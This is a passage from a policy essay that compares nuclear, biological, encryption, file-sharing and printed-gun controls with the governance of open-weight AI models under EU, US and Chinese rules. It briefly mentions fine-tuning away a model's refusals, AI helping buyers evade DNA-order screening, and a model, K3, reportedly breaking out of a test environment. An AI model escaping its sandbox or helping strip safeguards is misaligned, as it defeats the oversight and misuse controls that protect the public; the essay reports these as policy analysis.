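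The difference between the 25 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy warned of and today's nine is the best-known evidence that non-proliferation worked, but it probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger, and nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. Asterisk lists eight countries that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought might have them by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa did build them, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. Japan and West Germany had American protection, which gave them less reason to want a bomb even without the treaty.

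The system has also failed in ways that matter for AI. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs were easy to pass on, but each buyer had to acquire machines and uranium, which took years and gave intelligence agencies a chance to notice.

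Controlling who has nuclear weapons hasn't stopped the countries that have them from building more. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Biotechnology

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further than the nuclear treaty, because it bans biological weapons for everybody. Nearly 190 countries have joined, but the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, after the Soviet collapse. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s designing an inspection system, but in 2001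 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

Inspection would be hard in any case. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory that does either may fit in an ordinary building. There is also no equivalent of the six tonnes of uranium, because a few living cells can multiply into as many as anyone wants.

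Even so, biological attacks have been rare. The treaty may be part of the reason, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. The practical difficulty of carrying out an attack has probably mattered too. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo and made nobody seriously ill, because it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. Better advice might have corrected that mistake, which is one reason people worry about AI models that can give advice on biology.

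Screening DNA orders could provide some of the control that the treaty lacks, because people who can't get a pathogen from nature or another laboratory may have to order parts of it. In mid-2026 screening was still mostly voluntary. The blog post *S3741 and the art of not dying of* reported that no country had passed a law requiring suppliers to screen. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen orders, has long estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity.

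The United States came closest, with a framework published in 2024 that tied screening to federal research money. Suppliers that wanted to sell to federally funded scientists had to declare that they complied. They had to take six steps from 26 April 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. In May 2025 an executive order paused the scheme.

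On 29 January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would require every gene synthesis supplier with American customers to screen orders, with audits and test orders to check compliance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. In April 2026 the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no progress beyond the bill's introduction. California was considering a similar law.

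A legal duty to screen DNA orders wouldn't be enough by itself. The Scientist's opinion article *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* points out that screening works best on sequences that resemble known threats. AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but does the same thing, or help a buyer split an order into parts that look harmless separately. So although DNA suppliers are a chokepoint, they will have to keep improving their screening as biology models improve.

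### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until the 1990s, strong encryption was mainly a tool of armies and spies, and American law classed it as a munition. A company needed a licence to export it and could generally get one only for weak versions with 40-bit keys.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tried a billion a second would try them all in 18 minutes. It would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. The export rules therefore allowed Americans to sell foreigners encryption that a government could break, but made it hard to sell them anything stronger.

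In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program that ran on an ordinary computer and used 128-bit keys. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The American authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. Export rules for books were much looser, so people could legally export the book, scan its pages and rebuild the program.

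Academics also challenged the rules in court. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, describes two of their cases. In *Bernstein*, a professor objected to needing a licence to publish the code for his encryption algorithm. An appeals court held in 1999 that source code of this kind was expression, because cryptographers used it to explain ideas to one another, but the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers source code. It left a lower court to decide whether the export rules could stand.

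By then the government had largely given way. In January 2000 it let companies export strong encryption in consumer products, and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. The court cases contributed, but so did American software companies, which were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shops, which needed to protect card numbers.

The controls had some effect while they lasted. Foreigners who used the standard export version of an American web browser got weak encryption, and most probably never looked for anything better. People with a reason to hide their messages could use PGP, so the policy worked best on those the government had least reason to spy on. In 2015 many browsers and websites still supported export-grade keys from the 1990s, and researchers found that attackers could force them to use these weak keys.

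American export controls on AI have so far moved in the opposite direction, becoming more specific about software. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces them from chips to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and then to Fable and Mythos by name. None of these controls covers files that the public already has, which the encryption rules failed to restrict.

Anyone with a home computer could run PGP, and a copy made in 1991 protected messages as well as the original did. Running a full copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3, by contrast, takes at least a server full of data-centre chips, and better models will probably overtake it within a year or so. A government that can't stop people from copying K3 can still affect how many of them run it on a large scale.

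### File sharing

Napster, which started in 1999, let people download songs from one another's computers. The music never passed through Napster's servers, but they held the index that users searched to find out whose computer had a song. Record companies sued in December 1999. In July 2001, after the courts had ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs off the service, it switched off its servers. Millions of people still had the songs on their hard drives but could no longer use Napster to find one another's copies.

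The programs that followed did without a central index. In March 2000 programmers at Nullsoft, owned by AOL, put Gnutella online, and AOL took it down within about a day. People had already copied it, and others worked out how it communicated and wrote their own versions. A Gnutella search passes from one user's computer to the next, so there is no central server for a court to shut down. Courts could still punish companies that promoted such software. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the makers of Grokster, another file-sharing program, could be liable because they had encouraged people to infringe copyright. Grokster closed, but copies of its software kept working.

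Between 2003 and 2008, the American record companies also sued about 35,000 of their customers for sharing files. If 30 million Americans were sharing files, that was roughly one in 850 file sharers. Users who feared a lawsuit may have stopped, but the risk was small. The industry gave up suing individuals on this scale because of the cost and the bad publicity.

Seeing who was sharing files was never the main difficulty, because anyone who joins a public file-sharing network can record the others' internet addresses. A company working for Sony Music sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about its subscribers in roughly two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). More than 50 record labels sued Cox in 2018 for doing too little in response. They won a billion-dollar verdict,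 but an appeals court ordered a new trial over the amount.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ended the case in Cox's favour. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a provider isn't liable merely because it knows its customers are infringing copyright. It must have encouraged them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement. The ruling concerns copyright and doesn't settle what a company that hosts AI models owes to people harmed by its customers. But if courts applied the same test to such companies, telling a host about misuse would not be enough to make it liable. A legislature that wanted hosts to act on complaints would have to pass a law requiring it.

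Legal services did more to reduce piracy than lawsuits did. Apple opened its music shop in 2003 and Spotify launched in 2008. By the 2010s, people could play almost any song immediately, without risking viruses, for a small monthly fee or in exchange for hearing a few advertisements. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by about 40 per cent between 1999 and 2014, then recovered as people took out subscriptions. Piracy continued, but it no longer threatened the industry's survival.

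Hosted AI models may have a similar effect. Most people will not rent a server to run K3 if a cheap service with filters does the same work. The comparison fails for people who specifically want a model without filters, because a legal service can't offer them one.

### Printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot and has no serial number. Anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make the main parts. Within days the State Department, citing weapons export rules, ordered the company to remove the files, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The company sued, and in 2018 the department settled and agreed to let it publish.

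New Jersey then tried to keep the files out of the state. Its attorney general threatened legal action in July 2018, and Defense Distributed took its downloads offline and mailed customers the files on USB drives instead. In November the state made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, or to send the files to anyone in New Jersey who lacks one. Since 2020 the company has offered downloads on its website again, but it screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has changed how one identifiable company behaves, but it can't remove the copies that other people have posted elsewhere.

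Defense Distributed argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, but the Third Circuit rejected the claim in February 2026. The judges held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but doesn't do so automatically. A court has to consider what the code is for, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code expresses. "Purely functional" code gets no protection, and the company had not explained what its files expressed. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, presents the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the ruling also improved technology companies' chances of having their code protected, if judges find it expressive enough.

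The case may continue. In April the court refused to rehear it, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

The ruling would matter for AI if an American state banned people from sharing certain weights. The professors in the encryption cases could say that other programmers read their code, but nobody reads a file of 2.8 trillion numbers. The file's main purpose is to make a computer do something, so it looks more functional than expressive under the Third Circuit's approach. A developer might reply that researchers study weights and publish what they learn. The judges were not considering AI, and their decision binds courts in only a few states.

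Other governments have concentrated on the gun and its maker. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for making printed guns. Police had learned of the guns partly because he showed them off online. New South Wales, in Australia, has made it a crime even to possess the digital plans without permission. A ban on possession lets police charge people they find with the files, but it doesn't help police find the files.

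Laws against making guns also work better where ammunition is hard to get. A printer can't make a cartridge, so a country that strictly controls ammunition can still limit the use of printed guns. Such controls can be evaded, however. The man who killed Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, in 2022 had made his own gunpowder at home, as well as a gun built from metal pipes rather than printed. In the United States, where ordinary guns are easy to buy, printable gun designs add less to what criminals can already get, but they help people who want a gun that police can't trace.

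### The cases side by side

| Case | Scarce material | Cost of another copy | Can outsiders see the use? | Who has to comply | What control achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | As much material as the first bomb | Often, since plants and tests are hard to hide | A few dozen states with nuclear industries | Nine armed states, not the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared |
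| Biotechnology | None for natural germs; made-to-order DNA for some others | Very little, because germs multiply | Rarely | Every laboratory and DNA supplier | A strong taboo, but a huge secret Soviet programme |
| Encryption | None | Almost nothing | Messages yes, contents no | Every programmer and website | Weaker products abroad for about ten years |
| File sharing | None | Almost nothing | Yes, on public networks | First Napster, then millions of users | Closed Napster; piracy shrank once legal services were better |
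| Printed guns | Ammunition, in some countries | Almost nothing for the file, hours of printing for the gun | Seldom before police find a gun | Everyone with a printer | Convicted some makers; the files are still available |
| Open-weight models | Chips, for large models | Almost nothing for the file | By a commercial host, but not on a private machine | A few developers before release, everyone afterwards | Too early to say |

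These are five well-known cases, not a random sample, and their features tend to occur together. When a material is scarce, for example, few parties have it and inspectors know where to look. The cases therefore cannot show how much each feature contributed on its own.

These technologies also bear on only one of the two questions about AI, whether rules can reach the people who use it. A centrifuge, a cipher and a printed pistol do nothing until somebody uses them, so nobody had to worry about them pursuing their own aims. A germ comes closest to an AI agent, because it can keep spreading after its maker loses control of it, but it can't plan or look for a way around the people trying to stop it. Even a perfect equivalent of the nuclear inspection system for AI would therefore not solve Bostrom's control problem.

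### Is a chip like uranium?

Scholars disagree most about the nuclear comparison, partly because prominent people in AI have used it. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international agency like the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as a model.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is useful in almost every trade, whereas nuclear energy has one dominant military use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that the nuclear regime is possible because a group of countries can keep a key ingredient from everyone else, and that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought large numbers of them into China, and Chinese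 manufacturers may eventually make their own. Finally, they argue that AI's value rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes how other countries treat it.

AI does seem to be more generally useful than nuclear technology, which makes it harder to control. A country that can't enrich uranium can buy reactor fuel abroad with little loss. But if it can't get good AI, it may fall behind in medicine, business and science all at once, so it has much more reason to evade the rules.

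The argument about gradual value holds for writing software or translating documents. It is weaker for the abilities that frighten people most, because a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would stay dangerous however old it was.

Which side is right about chips depends on what one wants to control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip rules as the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime that depends on a handful of producers, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. That is fewer parties than the nuclear treaty needs. But chips are harder to track than uranium, because they don't emit radiation and Nvidia alone sells millions of them a year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which one network smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of H100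 and H200 chips in about eight months. At roughly 30,000 dollars each, that is about 5,000 chips. Based on the estimates given earlier for 10,000 H100s, 5,000 chips could repeat Kimi K2.5's training in about five weeks.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has also stayed about the same for decades, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI has fallen by a factor of perhaps 2.8 a year. If the uranium requirement had fallen as fast, a bomb that took 25 kilograms would take less than 150 grams five years later, and inspectors would have to watch every hospital and university with a small supply.

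Other scholars defend part of the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that most of them don't need the two technologies to be alike, because they use the nuclear case to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to learn from failures, or to show that governments have taken bold ideas seriously before. Baker, one of the researchers she discusses, studied how countries verified arms-control agreements. He argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder if the treaty focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, who made the case for governing compute, borrow the idea of controlling a physical input but acknowledge that released weights, which can be posted online, have no nuclear equivalent.

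In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make America's lead permanent, according to a study by Boudreaux and others that Hatz reviews. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. China would probably see an American proposal to stop the release of open-weight models much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, since America's best models are closed and China's most successful ones are open.

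Some sceptics add that no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has frightened governments into cooperating. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders are slower to control information technologies because the harm is less tangible and restraint may mean giving up a national advantage. The argument has some merit, but RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns that the usual story, in which the shock of 1945 persuaded leaders to stop proliferation, is too simple. More than 20 years passed between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

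Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for products and industries, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. This approach suits companies that want to sell AI in many countries and need customers to trust it. It does much less to stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it, because that person isn't seeking anyone's approval.

### What successful control needed

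The nuclear regime lasted because every new bomb needs more of the controlled material. Controls on material still constrain people who have leaked designs, which rules about files can't do. Large open-weight models partly share this dependence on a physical input, since anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of K3 needs thousands of chips, but smaller models don't. If models that fit on a consumer graphics card keep matching the leading models of a year earlier, chips will limit the scale of misuse but not access to last year's abilities.

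Napster could be shut down because all its users relied on one company's servers. Open-weight models have a similar single point of control only before publication. After that, most people still go through Hugging Face and the large commercial hosts, but users who lose access can turn to copies elsewhere, as Gnutella's users did.

Control also depended partly on whether the people who had to comply wanted it to succeed. The superpowers did, because more nuclear states would have reduced their own power. Music listeners complied once the legal service was better than the illegal one. American software companies fought the encryption rules, which cost them sales, and eventually won. Open-weight models are hard to control in this respect because companies that would have to comply benefit from their spread. Nvidia profits when more people run models, and Chinese developers gain customers and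 influence abroad by publishing theirs. Cheap hosted access can win over ordinary users, but it doesn't persuade developers to withhold weights.

Visible use helped the authorities only when they could act on what they saw. Cox's subscribers were easy to identify, but Sony still couldn't make Cox disconnect them. With AI, hosts are the ones who can both see how models are used and act on it. Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a good alternative would push people towards private machines and foreign providers that nobody monitors. His evidence includes a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using banned AI tools. The tools were mostly public services, so the survey is better evidence that people evade workplace bans than that they would download a model to do so. But the encryption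 rules led to the same kind of evasion, and a government that restricted hosts heavily would risk losing its best source of information about how people use open models.

Success also depended on how much failure people could tolerate. Record companies can prosper while some people steal music, and a country can live with a few printed pistols. Likewise, partial control of open-weight models can be worthwhile against fraud, spam or most hacking, where making misuse slower and more expensive reduces the total harm. For a pandemic weapon, the encryption, file-sharing and printed-gun cases are discouraging, because in each the authorities acted after the files were public and determined people kept their copies. Control of such a danger would have to come before the weights are published, or at a physical step such as buying DNA.

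## What have governments tried with open-weight models, and what can still work?

By late 2026 the European Union had a law that applies to some developers before they publish a model's weights, and China had drafted one. The United States relied on voluntary tests while politicians argued about banning Chinese models.

### The European exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops the model and offers it in Europe, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

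Providers don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or other businesses if they publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its design and use. Anyone can examine such a model, so the developer's paperwork is less necessary. The duties on copyright and training data still apply, because outsiders can't learn much about the data from the weights.

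Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Moonshot AI requires such an agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3, so K3 probably doesn't qualify, even though anyone can download it.

The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly the risk that a very capable model causes serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Publishing the weights makes such a model easier to study but doesn't reduce the danger, so the provider still has to test it, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to prevent theft makes sense only until the weights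 are published.

Kimi K2.5 falls below the compute threshold, but the stricter duties probably cover the newest large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs had reached about 2 × 10²⁵ by October 2026.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For K2.5, the line would be

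5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

A developer with 10,000 H100 chips would need five or six days to use that much. Someone who removed K2.5's refusals by fine-tuning it on 16 H100s for ten hours would use about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1/8,000 of the amount that would make them a provider. The guidelines spare thousands of harmless fine-tuners a lot of paperwork, but they also leave out the way of making a model dangerous that needs the least compute.

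The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A recall achieves little once people have downloaded a model, so these powers work best on developers that want to keep European customers. A small foreign laboratory that posts a model online and sells nothing in Europe can probably ignore a fine.

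### American rules and the argument about Chinese models

American export rules have so far not restricted published weights. Even the diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence only for the weights of the largest closed models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration moved to withdraw that rule in May 2025.

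US officials had reasons not to restrict open-weight models. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns in *Geopolitical Considerations* that foreign states could use American weights to strengthen their armed forces, but it also expects open weights to help the United States work with allies and developing countries. In August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

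After Moonshot AI released K3 in July 2026, the debate turned to models entering the United States. On 24 July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the US administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed organisations. Six weeks later, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) said the administration was reportedly still considering this, along with an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. An Entity List designation would make it harder for Moonshot AI to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading K3.

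Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own purchasing. In December 2025, for instance, the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A government can enforce such a rule because it knows what it buys and runs.

Businesses that use open models objected to anything broader. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote on 22 July that a ban would raise start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept access to the models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that nearly half of the founders who answered a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. The think tank wants prosecutors to pursue harmful conduct regardless of the software used.

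Testing has wider support than a ban. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for evaluating high-risk frontier models before deployment, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). Because the framework is voluntary, developers may publish weights without taking part. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government's review should cover these models too. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce significant and foreseeable risks.

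A compulsory scheme would face a challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting their release would still be a prior restraint. The Third Circuit's ruling on printable gun files supports their view of weights, since it gave no protection to purely functional code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Short deadlines for decisions and quick appeals to a judge would be obvious protections to include, because without them officials could block a model by never deciding.

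### China's draft export rules

The day after K3 went on sale, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi turned next to security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against losing control of AI. Even so, some observers took his call for openness as a promise that Chinese developers would go on publishing everything.

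Webster concludes that Beijing could have stopped the release of K3 but judged the risk acceptable. Open models had brought Chinese developers attention, investment and foreign users while the developers were short of chips to serve customers themselves. He doubts that the Communist Party fears dissidents armed with open models, since it already monitors the platforms they would need to reach the public. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds.

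Also in July, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that China's Commerce Ministry was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about export controls. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that one stated aim was "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

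The proposal is mostly a licensing system, though people often call it an export ban. It would ban exports of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the banned technologies as including AI tools that generate malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, agents for use in defence or core government systems, and models trained on what the state classes as its "core data".

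For large models in general, a company would need a licence to export the weights or the private source code if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or how often people use it.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute limit by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter limit, including K3. The difference arises largely because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it would need about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations. If it used all its parameters for every token, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough. The parameter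 limit therefore covers models that the compute limit doesn't, but a developer could avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking condition is harder to plan around, because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

How a company takes a model abroad matters as much as the model's size. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists, which describe several arrangements for models in the licensed group.

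| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Continues to distribute weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence needed |

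On paper, Beijing would still let developers publish large models. The ministry says exports under an automatic licence could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. But the ministry would have a list of new releases and a procedure it could later make stricter.

Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting listed technologies, which according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal includes licensing a model's weights abroad. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a section for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If so, registration delayed them by less than a week.

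The rest remains a draft. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as proposed in its 3 December article, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

Chinese developers have become more careful in the meantime. Ding and Anderson link the proposed ban on attack tools to Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model's weights and to Tencent's and Moonshot AI's cuts to their models' hacking abilities. This is plausible, because a general model that could write sophisticated malicious code might fall under the ban, and removing the ability would avoid the problem. But Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security before publishing it in August, two months before the draft ban came out. Alibaba also sells cloud services, so it has a commercial reason to make customers come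 to it for its best model.

### What a ban could reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on these models can work "only at the right chokepoints". In November, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out. The answers differ for each group that a ban, such as a hypothetical US ban on K3, would have to affect.

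| Target | What the ban could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | Fine those that use K3 openly | Firms that run it privately or don't know their model is based on it |
| American cloud hosts | Stop them from selling access to K3 | Foreign hosts, and customers who rent chips and run K3 themselves |
| Download sites | Make American sites delete the file | Foreign sites and direct sharing |
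| Existing copies | Make it illegal to use them | The files themselves |
| Foreign users | Very little | Nearly all of them |
| Criminals | Add a charge once police catch them | Their access to the model |

The ban would affect hosts most. Few people have the hardware to run K3, so many users would switch to another model if American companies stopped offering it. To catch the rest, cloud companies would have to monitor what their customers run on rented chips far more than they do today.

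Modified models would cause constant disputes under a ban. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. Identifying such models also takes some work. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, people who looked at the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, found that it was based on DeepSeek V3. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could have edited those files.

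A ban could still keep a model with hidden faults out of power stations, or protect American developers from cheap competition. It would do little to prevent deliberate misuse because, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei put it, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Sharma also doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

Just Security points out that export controls on American open models would require developers to check who their customers were, which would end open access, and that misuse inside the United States would continue. Such controls would in effect close the model, which may be right if it is too dangerous to publish.

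### Anthropic's three measures

In his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The first two would mainly slow Chinese developers. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, and he says this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. He wants action against distillation as well as chip controls because distillation lets Chinese developers achieve more with the chips they have. He doesn't say exactly how to stop it. Developers could share information about suspicious customers, but competition law may discourage rivals from working together, and the leading American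 developers have asked Congress to protect them from that law.

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes granting that protection only to developers that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' trade secrets. The think tank admits that few models may meet all these conditions.

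Only Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing deals directly with the danger that an open release adds. Testers would check each model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for "alignment risks", the danger that it won't do what people intend. The tests would address the control problem as well as misuse. As an example of the control problem, Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

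Critics suspect that such rules would favour large companies. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his blog dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, asks whether restricting releases would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. The cost of testing is one reason to worry. If testing a model cost 2 million dollars, it would add 0.2 per cent to the budget of a company that spent a billion on training, but 20 per cent to the budget of one that spent 10 million.

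Amodei points to industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This would protect small developers at first. But as training gets cheaper, a rule requiring tests for any model above a fixed level of danger would eventually cover some university laboratories. Raising the level every year would spare the laboratories but leave dangerous models untested. Public testers such as the British and American institutes could pay for small developers' tests instead.

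The pass mark matters even more than the cost. Suppose a closed and an open model both have the knowledge to help an amateur build a weapon, and both are trained to refuse. The closed model might pass because its developer monitors customers and can block them, while the open one fails because anyone can remove its refusals. The same rule would then, in practice, forbid the open release. This would be justified if the danger were real, but it would also leave the market to companies like Anthropic. The people who set the pass mark should therefore not work for any competitor, and outsiders should be able to check their evidence.

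### Releasing models in tiers

After testing a model, a developer can choose a level of access between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly, and proposed tiers of access based on an assessment of each model's risks.

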